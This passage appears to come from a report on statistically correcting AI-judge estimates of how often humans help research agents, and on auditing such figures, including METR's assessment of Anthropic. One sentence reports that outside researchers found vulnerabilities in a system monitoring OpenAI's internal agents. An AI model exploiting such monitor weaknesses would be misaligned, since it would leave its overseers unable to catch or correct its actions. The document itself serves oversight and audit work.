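In the labelled sample of 200 tasks, the classifier missed 25 tasks in which a human helped and wrongly flagged 7 others. It therefore undercounted by 18 tasks, or 9 percentage points. Adding those 9 points to the classifier's figure gives a corrected rate of 64%.

Human labellers found that the agent had help in 61% of the 200 tasks. The corrected rate is higher because this sample seems to contain slightly less help than the larger set. The classifier marked 52% of the sample as helped, compared with 55% of the larger set, and the method uses that gap to adjust for a sample that differs by chance.

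The margin of error has one part for the differences and one for the classifier's average:

1.96 × √(variance of the differences ÷ 200 + variance of the classifier's labels ÷ 2,000)

The two variances are about 0.152 and 0.248, which gives a margin of error of 5.8 percentage points. The margin is small when people and the classifier mostly agree, because most of the differences are zero.

A refined version, PPI++, adds only a fraction of the difference between the classifier's two rates to the human result. Here the best weight for that difference is about 0.61, so the estimate is 61% + 0.61 × (55% − 52%), or 63%. The weight falls towards zero if the classifier's labels are poor predictors of the human ones, so a bad classifier has little effect on the estimate.

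The table compares the methods on these same tasks. For Rogan-Gladen, sensitivity and specificity come from the 200 human labels.

| Method | Estimated intervention rate | 95% margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone, uncorrected | 55% | 2.2, ignoring classifier error |
| 200 human labels alone | 61% | 6.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 65% | 8.0 |
| PPI | 64% | 5.8 |
| PPI++ | 63% | 5.1 |

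Rogan-Gladen is less precise here than using the human labels alone, and plain PPI can be too when help is rare. If people help with 5% of short tasks and the classifier has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%, 200 human labels alone give a margin of error of 3.0 percentage points. Adding the classifier's labels gives a margin of about 6 points with Rogan-Gladen, 4.5 with plain PPI and 2.7 with PPI++.

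PPI makes no assumption about how the classifier reaches its labels, so when the classifier abstains, the company can count the abstention as 0.5 or any other fixed number. The human labels correct for that choice too, but only if the random sample includes tasks on which the classifier abstained.

The sample should also include tasks that the judge labelled as failures. If people review only the tasks it labelled as successes, they can correct the help labels but can't find successes that it mislabelled as failures. With a random sample of all tasks, the company can estimate the share that succeeded with help and the share that succeeded at all, then divide the first by the second. It can calculate the margin of error with the bootstrap, which means randomly resampling both sets of tasks thousands of times and repeating the full calculation each time.

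### What each method assumes

Angelopoulos and colleagues' basic method requires the labelled and unlabelled tasks to come from the same population, which a company can ensure by choosing the labelled tasks at random. The Rogan-Gladen method requires only that the classifier's sensitivity and specificity be the same in both sets, even if the share of tasks with human help differs.

| | Rogan-Gladen | PPI |
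|---|---|---|
| What the human labels measure | Sensitivity and specificity | The average difference between human and AI labels |
| What has to stay the same | Both error rates | The whole mix of tasks |
| How the company can ensure this | It can't, but it can check with new labels | By drawing the labelled tasks at random |
| If the classifier is poor | The margin grows without limit | PPI++ falls back on the human labels |
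| Labels other than yes or no | Needs error rates for every pair of labels | Works directly with any number |

This difference matters when a company reuses old human labels. Suppose sensitivity stays at 80% and specificity at 90%, but the true intervention rate falls from 64% to 40% from one month to the next. The classifier then gives a rate of 38%. Rogan-Gladen with the first month's error rates corrects this to 40%, while adding the first month's PPI correction of 9 points gives 47%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason.

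For autonomy figures, the advantage is smaller than it looks, because a change large enough to move the intervention rate that far would probably also change the transcripts and therefore the classifier's error rates. A company that labels a new random sample for each edition doesn't need either set of old numbers.

With a stratified sample, both methods need the scaling step described earlier. In that example, the estimate of 480 helped tasks out of 1,000 is already a corrected rate of 48%, with a margin of about 5 points.

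### Replies and improvements

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) replied to the proposal by Lee and colleagues in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They proved that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen, and that for yes-or-no labels PPI++ with the best weight matches the most efficient estimator they could derive. The proof assumes that the company chose the human-labelled tasks at random, so it doesn't cover the changes between months that concerned Lee and colleagues.

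Lee and colleagues report a related limitation in the published version of their paper. Even with an unlimited number of AI labels, their correction is more precise than human labels alone only if the AI classifier is accurate enough. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% when the true rate is 50%, 89% when it is 20%, and 96% when it is 5%. None of the seven AI judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although the stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came close. On AlpacaEval, another test of chatbot answers, even the small GPT-4.1-mini met it.

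Fiedler's simulations also favoured PPI++ when the judge was poor. In the biology example, PPI++ at least correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points instead of 4.8, and its interval excluded the true value. Fiedler concludes that a company with a weak judge should make a weaker claim rather than search for the estimator that gives the most favourable result.

*Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023), an independent study, found that PPI's intervals contained the true value as often as they should, while treating predictions as real measurements gave invalid results. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) adapts PPI to the small samples common in AI evaluation. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead uses the judge's error rates in a maximum-likelihood estimate, which picks the values that make the observed labels most probable.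 This method can also let the judge's accuracy differ between kinds of output, which would suit a classifier that does worse on long transcripts.

### How many human labels a judge can save

In the worked example, PPI++ made 200 human labels as informative as about 350 would have been alone. Unlimited AI labels would raise that figure only to about 380, because the 200 human labels still limit how well the company can measure the classifier's errors.

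Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased method can do better under these conditions. The greatest possible gain depends on the correlation *r* between the human and AI labels:

1 ÷ (1 − *r*²)

In the example *r* is 0.69, so each human label can be worth at most 1.9.

Their best-known result is that *r*² can't exceed one half if the judge's labels match the true ones at least half the time, but no more often than the assessed model succeeds. However many AI labels the company adds, its estimate is then at most as precise as one from twice as many human labels alone. The theorem applies to yes-or-no labels when the human-labelled cases are a random sample and the method is right on average and uses only the two sets of labels.

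For an intervention rate, "success" can mean finishing without help. If agents finish 95% of short tasks alone, a classifier has to agree with people in more than 95% of cases before it could more than double the value of the human labels. The next table shows the limits for classifiers with equal sensitivity and specificity.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Most that one human label can be worth if people help with 50% of tasks | If people help with 5% |
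|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 95% | 5.3 | 1.8 |

High agreement with people doesn't guarantee that a classifier will reduce the number of human labels needed. The nearly useless classifier described earlier agreed with people on 91% of tasks, but combining its labels with 1,000 human labels would give an estimate only as precise as one from about 1,003 human labels alone.

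Dorner and colleagues then measured the limits on two benchmarks. The gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. Having the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped somewhat, but the gain was still below a factor of two when the judge was weaker than the model it assessed.

The limit is less strict if judging is much easier than doing the task. In a version of the theorem for PPI, the limit rises to a factor of four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the assessed model. Savings of more than a factor of two occur outside AI evaluation. Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 human labels with PPI, and 449 without it, to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms.

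Recognising that a user corrected an agent is probably easier than doing the agent's research, so a company with a good classifier might need less than half as many human labels to measure interventions on long tasks. A large reduction is less likely for success labels, because a judge often has to understand the research to tell whether it worked.

### Choosing what to publish

A company should first ask whether it needs the AI labels. If people find human help in 64% of a random sample of transcripts, about 50 human labels are enough to put the whole 95% confidence interval above 50%. If they find it in 55%, it takes about 400. If the company only wants to claim that a majority of transcripts include human help, having people read a sample may take less work than building and testing a classifier.

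AI labels become more useful when a company wants many figures. Suppose it wants one for each combination of seven months and five task lengths, each as precise as 200 human labels would make it. Without AI labels, people would have to label 7,000 tasks. If the company used PPI++ with a classifier as good as the one in the worked example, and ten times as many AI labels as human ones, people would have to label about 4,000.

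The company should fix the required precision before it sees the results, then follow this rule:

| Situation | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Human labels from a random sample are precise enough for the claim | The human result, without AI labels |
| They are not, but PPI++ makes the margin small enough | The PPI++ result, with the uncorrected rate, the number of human labels, and the classifier's sensitivity and specificity |
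| The only human labels come from other tasks or an earlier period | No figure until people have labelled a new random sample |
| The margin is still too wide after correction | A weaker claim that the whole interval supports, or no figure |
| Labellers often can't tell whether a person helped | No figure until the company has better records or a clearer codebook |

A company without new human labels can still show how far its uncorrected rate could be from the true rate. If it reports 55% and believes that sensitivity is between 80% and 95% and specificity is between 75% and 90%, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a true rate between 43% and 64%. The company can publish that range as a calculation from assumed error rates, but it can't claim to have measured that people helped with over half of the tasks.

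## What an outside audit would have to do

A company can use human labels to correct its classifier's figure, but outsiders still have to trust its account of which sessions it counted, how it drew the sample and what the labellers found. An audit replaces some of that trust with evidence, and how much depends on what the company lets the auditor see.

### Four depths of audit

| Depth | What the auditor needs | What the audit can detect |
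|---|---|---|
| Reading the method | The codebook, the judge's prompt and version, the filters, and the definitions from earlier editions | Vague definitions, a convenient denominator, changes of method between editions |
| Recomputing the figure from stored labels | The full list of sessions before filtering, every label including abstentions, and the code that turns labels into a percentage | Arithmetic errors, missing sessions, abstentions counted as "no help" |
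| Relabelling a random sample | Raw transcripts, file histories, and a way to ask users what they did | Missed help, false alarms, failures that the judge counted as successes |
| Measuring autonomy by another route | Data that never passed through the judge, such as output, staff time or interviews | A figure that matches the company's records but gives a wrong impression of its research |

Reading the method takes little effort, and anyone can do it if the company publishes enough. An auditor can learn from it what the figure means, but not whether the company followed its own rules. The auditor also needs the earlier definitions of help, because a falling intervention rate may only reflect a narrower definition.

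To recompute the figure, the auditor needs the list of sessions as it was before any filtering. If the company removed sessions before it stored the labels, the remaining labels will reproduce the published percentage exactly, so a match would not reveal the removal. The auditor can check for missing sessions by comparing the list with records the company keeps for another purpose, such as its computing bills. If the listed sessions account for only 85% of the computation agents used, the company should explain the other 15%.

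Relabelling is the only one of these audits that directly measures the judge's errors. It works like the company's own check against human labels, except that the auditor draws the sample and chooses the readers. Judges from other developers can rate the same transcripts more cheaply, but they may make the same mistakes as the original judge. Relabelling can't detect help that left no record.

An auditor could avoid the labels altogether by measuring output instead. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the code's quality and verbosity hadn't changed, Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree. Even if the estimate is right, it can't confirm an autonomy figure, because a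 researcher could double her output while constantly correcting the agent.

Experiments in which people do some tasks with AI and others without it would give better evidence, but they are getting harder to run. METR (2026) started one in August 2025, after an earlier trial found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20%. More and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those developers presumably gain the most from it, so METR expects its estimate of the speedup to be too low and regards the data as unreliable.

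### One audit from sampling to verdict

Suppose a company announces that its agents complete most of their successful four-to-eight-hour tasks without human help. Its classifier labelled 10,000 tasks of that length as successes, 6,000 as failures and 4,000 as uncertain. It found human help in 4,400 of the successes, so the company published an intervention rate of 44%.

The auditor and the company agree on a rule before seeing any data. The 44% figure passes if the whole 95% interval for the audited rate lies within 10 percentage points of it, between 34% and 54%. It fails if the whole interval lies outside that range. Any other result is inconclusive.

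The rule determines how many tasks the auditor has to read. If about half of the tasks in the sample are real successes, a sample of 200 gives a margin of almost 10 points, so even a perfectly accurate figure would pass only about 4% of the time. The auditor therefore chooses 800 tasks, which reduces the margin to about 5 points. An accurate figure would then pass about 96% of the time, and one that was wrong by 10 points would pass in about one audit in 40.

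The company next hands over the full list of sessions, with a cryptographic hash of each transcript, a short code that changes if anybody edits the text. The auditor draws the 800 tasks at random after receiving the list, so the company can't edit the transcripts the auditor will read. The auditor also draws a smaller sample of tasks that the classifier placed in other length groups, in case some of them belonged in this one.

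Two readers label each task without seeing the classifier's labels, and a third settles disagreements. They use the company's codebook because the audit tests the company's claim. They can also see the file histories and ask users about edits that don't appear in the transcript.

| Classifier's label | Tasks in the sample | Real successes, according to the readers | Of these, with help |
|---|---|---|---|
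| Success | 400 | 350 | 198 |
| Failure | 240 | 20 | 14 |
| Uncertain | 160 | 80 | 60 |
| Total | 800 | 450 | 272 |

The audited intervention rate is 272 out of 450, or 60%, with a 95% interval of 56% to 65%. The whole interval is above 54%, so the figure fails the audit. The headline is also wrong, because the agents completed only about 40% of their successful tasks without human help.

The auditor can also show where the gap came from by correcting one problem at a time.

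| Correction | Intervention rate in the sample |
|---|---|
| None (176 of 400) | 44% |
| Remove the 50 false successes (166 of 350) | 47% |
| Replace the classifier's help labels with the readers' (198 of 350) | 57% |
| Add the 100 successes that the company left out (272 of 450) | 60% |

The largest problem was help that the classifier missed. An auditor who only recomputed the figure would have divided 4,400 by 10,000, got 44% and found nothing wrong.

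### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most complete precedent for an outside audit is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which the nonprofit METR published on 5 November. METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. It therefore studied automation in a different way and did not try to check an intervention rate.

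METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, who held about 15 interviews with staff. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of the material it could use:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
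- records of training computation and of gains in algorithmic efficiency
- headcount, and which staff had contributed to which advances
- lines of code, code submissions and spending on AI agents
- surveys in which teams estimated how much AI helped them
- internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously

Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. METR relied on records and conversations. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Two Anthropic researchers met METR's team often, collected data for it and did some of the analysis. Their help probably made the work better informed, but it also made METR partly dependent on the company it was assessing.

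METR's summary of the data doesn't mention the R&D Automation Index or the labels Claude assigned for it. Anthropic redacted the detailed description, so it's unclear from the summary whether METR saw the index or the labels. The assessment therefore doesn't show that METR checked the claim that Claude "leads" 26% of the work.

The main result concerned AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of general AI capability. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa explains, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions, for example about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was 1.4.

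Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR also learned that AI speeds up the research mainly by assisting people, which fits Anthropic's finding that most of the work is below AL4. But the rate of progress could have doubled with a true AL4 share of either 15% or 40%, so the doubling can't be used to check the 26% estimate.

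Staff gave much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, where people voted with emoji, they reported being about 12 times as productive with the best internal model as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives two of METR's reasons: people put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company as much. For example, an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait weeks for a training run.

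### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. METR could publish its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

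Outsiders can still check part of the argument by calculating their own trend in benchmark scores from released models. Infobae reports that Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models. But outsiders can't check those models' scores or the case for attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI.

They also can't tell whether another expert would have drawn the same conclusions. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own team did not fully agree. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

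Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would be commercially harmful and would help other developers go faster. That, he said, would increase the risks that worry METR.

That is a serious argument for hiding how a new training method works, but a much weaker one for hiding the evidence behind an autonomy figure, because an auditor mostly needs to publish counts. The tables in the hypothetical audit show how often the classifier was wrong without revealing what any researcher was working on. Breaking the counts down by task length wouldn't reveal a company's priorities, though breaking them down into hundreds of kinds of research might. A company that redacts the total numbers of missed interventions and false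 alarms should therefore have to give a specific reason.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed the sections on automated research in two of Anthropic's risk reports. It objected to the sample size and framing of the February report's staff survey, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Only someone who can compare the summary with the individual answers will find such a mistake. The equivalent mistake in an autonomy figure is counting abstentions as "no help". If a judge finds help in 55 tasks, finds none in 40 and abstains on 5, counting the abstentions this way lowers the intervention rate from 58% to 55%.

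METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key area of research. A figure can likewise be roughly right even when the developer's evidence for it is inadequate, so an auditor should judge the number and the evidence separately.

An auditor also has to say which of a company's decisions it did not examine. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

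The later review concerned Anthropic's August report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording was consistent with that number, but most readers would have imagined something lower. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

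METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The dispute was thus about a number close to a threshold, where verbal descriptions are least informative. "Over half" is imprecise in the same way, and a company can avoid this problem by publishing the percentage and its interval.

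### Confidentiality, privacy, cost and dependence

Research transcripts contain trade secrets, so a company will want to keep some of them out of an audit. The auditor can read the rest on the company's own computers and publish only counts. The auditor should also report how many sampled tasks the company withheld and treat them like abstentions, giving the highest and lowest possible rates. Withholding 5% of the successful tasks may not affect the verdict, but 30% would make most verdicts impossible.

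Staff may object to an audit because their transcripts could show mistakes or careless remarks. The auditor can remove names and agree not to tell managers what any individual did. The audit should also use sessions from before it was announced. Staff who know that an outsider will read their corrections may start making them in unrecorded conversations instead, which would make the agents look more independent than they are.

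The time required is a stronger objection. If a reader needs 30 minutes per transcript, reading 800 tasks twice takes 800 hours, or 100 working days. METR's whole assessment of Anthropic took only about 140 working days, assuming two and a half people worked five days a week for 11 weeks. Auditing every figure this way would be unrealistic, but a company could pay for one such audit a year and smaller checks in between. The correction methods that combine human and AI labels can somewhat reduce the number of transcripts people have to read.

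After METR placed six staff at Anthropic, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". In his experience, small teams find real problems in the areas they have time to reach, and the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance". This is a fair criticism of a general review in which auditors look wherever they can. It applies less to an audit of a single percentage, because anyone can calculate the margin of error for a random sample of 800 tasks, however many transcripts go unread.

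Auditors may also depend on the companies they audit. According to METR's *Featured Research* page, the nonprofit accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic and OpenAI give it access to their models and tokens to use them. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used the tokens from Anthropic mostly for data analysis. One member of the team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

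Relying on the company for access to transcripts probably threatens an auditor's independence more than accepting free tokens does. An auditor can buy tokens or run an open-weight model, but only the company can provide its transcripts. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Disclosing these ties helps readers judge them, but the auditor still has an incentive to soften its criticism.

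People should assign the labels that determine the audit's result. If an auditor asked Claude to relabel transcripts of Claude's work, the audit could repeat the errors it was supposed to find. Auditors can safely use AI to search for user messages or to write code that they then check. Kwa disclosed that Claude had checked the mathematics of the estimate about Anthropic's researchers and that no second person had. That risk is modest by comparison, since any reader can repeat the calculation.

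### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for developers to admit outside evaluators, and the company committed to doing so. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a team from METR access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits.

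Anthropic is developing three levels of access.

| Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, on chemical and biological weapons |
| More information | Without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator can publicly challenge | None announced |
| Employee-like access | Similar to the level above | METR |

A company that can block publication can hide a failed audit, so an audit of an autonomy figure requires at least the middle level. METR's new terms look better than those of its August-to-October assessment, which McCandlish described as separate from the embedded evaluators. Anthropic could redact anything non-public from that assessment, but it can now require only narrowly defined redactions. The exclusion of model architecture could still matter, because researchers' transcripts may often mention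 it.

These terms followed a dispute. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic became more open during the talks. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. The companies still choose their evaluators, which some experts see as a threat to independence. Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from holding equity in the company they assess.

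OpenAI has promised a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Outsiders have already worked inside the company for a shorter time. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting the live system, but METR has not verified this.

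An embedded team could audit an autonomy figure more easily than a visitor, because the team can learn how staff work and see whether a new definition coincides with a convenient result. UA.News reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The team would still have to decide to spend its limited time checking the classifier's labels.

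### Other measures of automation

Even a perfectly audited intervention rate measures only one aspect of automation. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and the effects of that automation. It argues that no single metric is enough, but that several can compensate for one another's weaknesses. Some of the metrics don't depend on an AI judge's labels, so they could be used to test an autonomy figure.

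| Metric | Effort for the company, according to Chan and colleagues | What it could add to an autonomy figure |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Whether people spend less time steering and repairing agents' work |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Fairly low | Whether AI makes important decisions or only routine ones |
| Later reviews of how well oversight worked | High | How many of the AI's errors people missed at first |
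| Researcher headcount, distribution of computation, and capital's share of research spending | Fairly low | Whether the company is replacing human work with computation |

Time records would be especially useful. If the intervention rate fell from 60% to 40% but researchers still spent as many hours correcting agents, the company would have to explain why. Perhaps each intervention took longer, staff had started many more tasks, or the classifier had begun to miss corrections.

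Chan and colleagues suggest that companies share sensitive metrics only with a select group, such as auditors or key government officials. They also recommend that governments set up confidential reporting and possibly publish industry-wide totals. These could show whether automation was spreading without revealing individual companies' secrets. But the public couldn't use them to check a particular company's claim, so the totals can't replace an audit of a figure that a company advertises.

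### The minimum to publish with an autonomy figure

A developer can publish the following without revealing its research.

| Item | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The definition of help, the unit of counting and any change since the last edition | To know what the figure measures and whether the trend is comparable |
| The number of sessions before filtering, and of tasks marked as successes, failures and uncertain | To recalculate the figure with another denominator |
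| The number of abstentions on help | To calculate the highest and lowest possible rates |
| The judge's model, version and prompt, and the dates of any changes | To see whether the judge and the agent are related and whether the standard moved |
| The full table of human labels against the judge's, and how people drew and labelled the sample | To calculate sensitivity and specificity |
| The uncorrected rate, the corrected rate and its margin of error | To see how much the result depends on the correction |
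| Who outside the company checked the figure, at what depth, and what the company withheld or redacted | To know how much of the figure still rests on trust |

If the prompt contains confidential details, the company can publish a version without them and show the auditor the original.

The company in the hypothetical audit could report most of its results in a short note. The note would give the task counts, the published 44%, the audited 60% with its interval, and the judge's accuracy in recognising help. Of the 350 successes that both the judge and the readers recognised, 198 involved help and 152 did not. The judge correctly marked 150 of the 198 with help (76%) and 136 of the 152 without it (89%).
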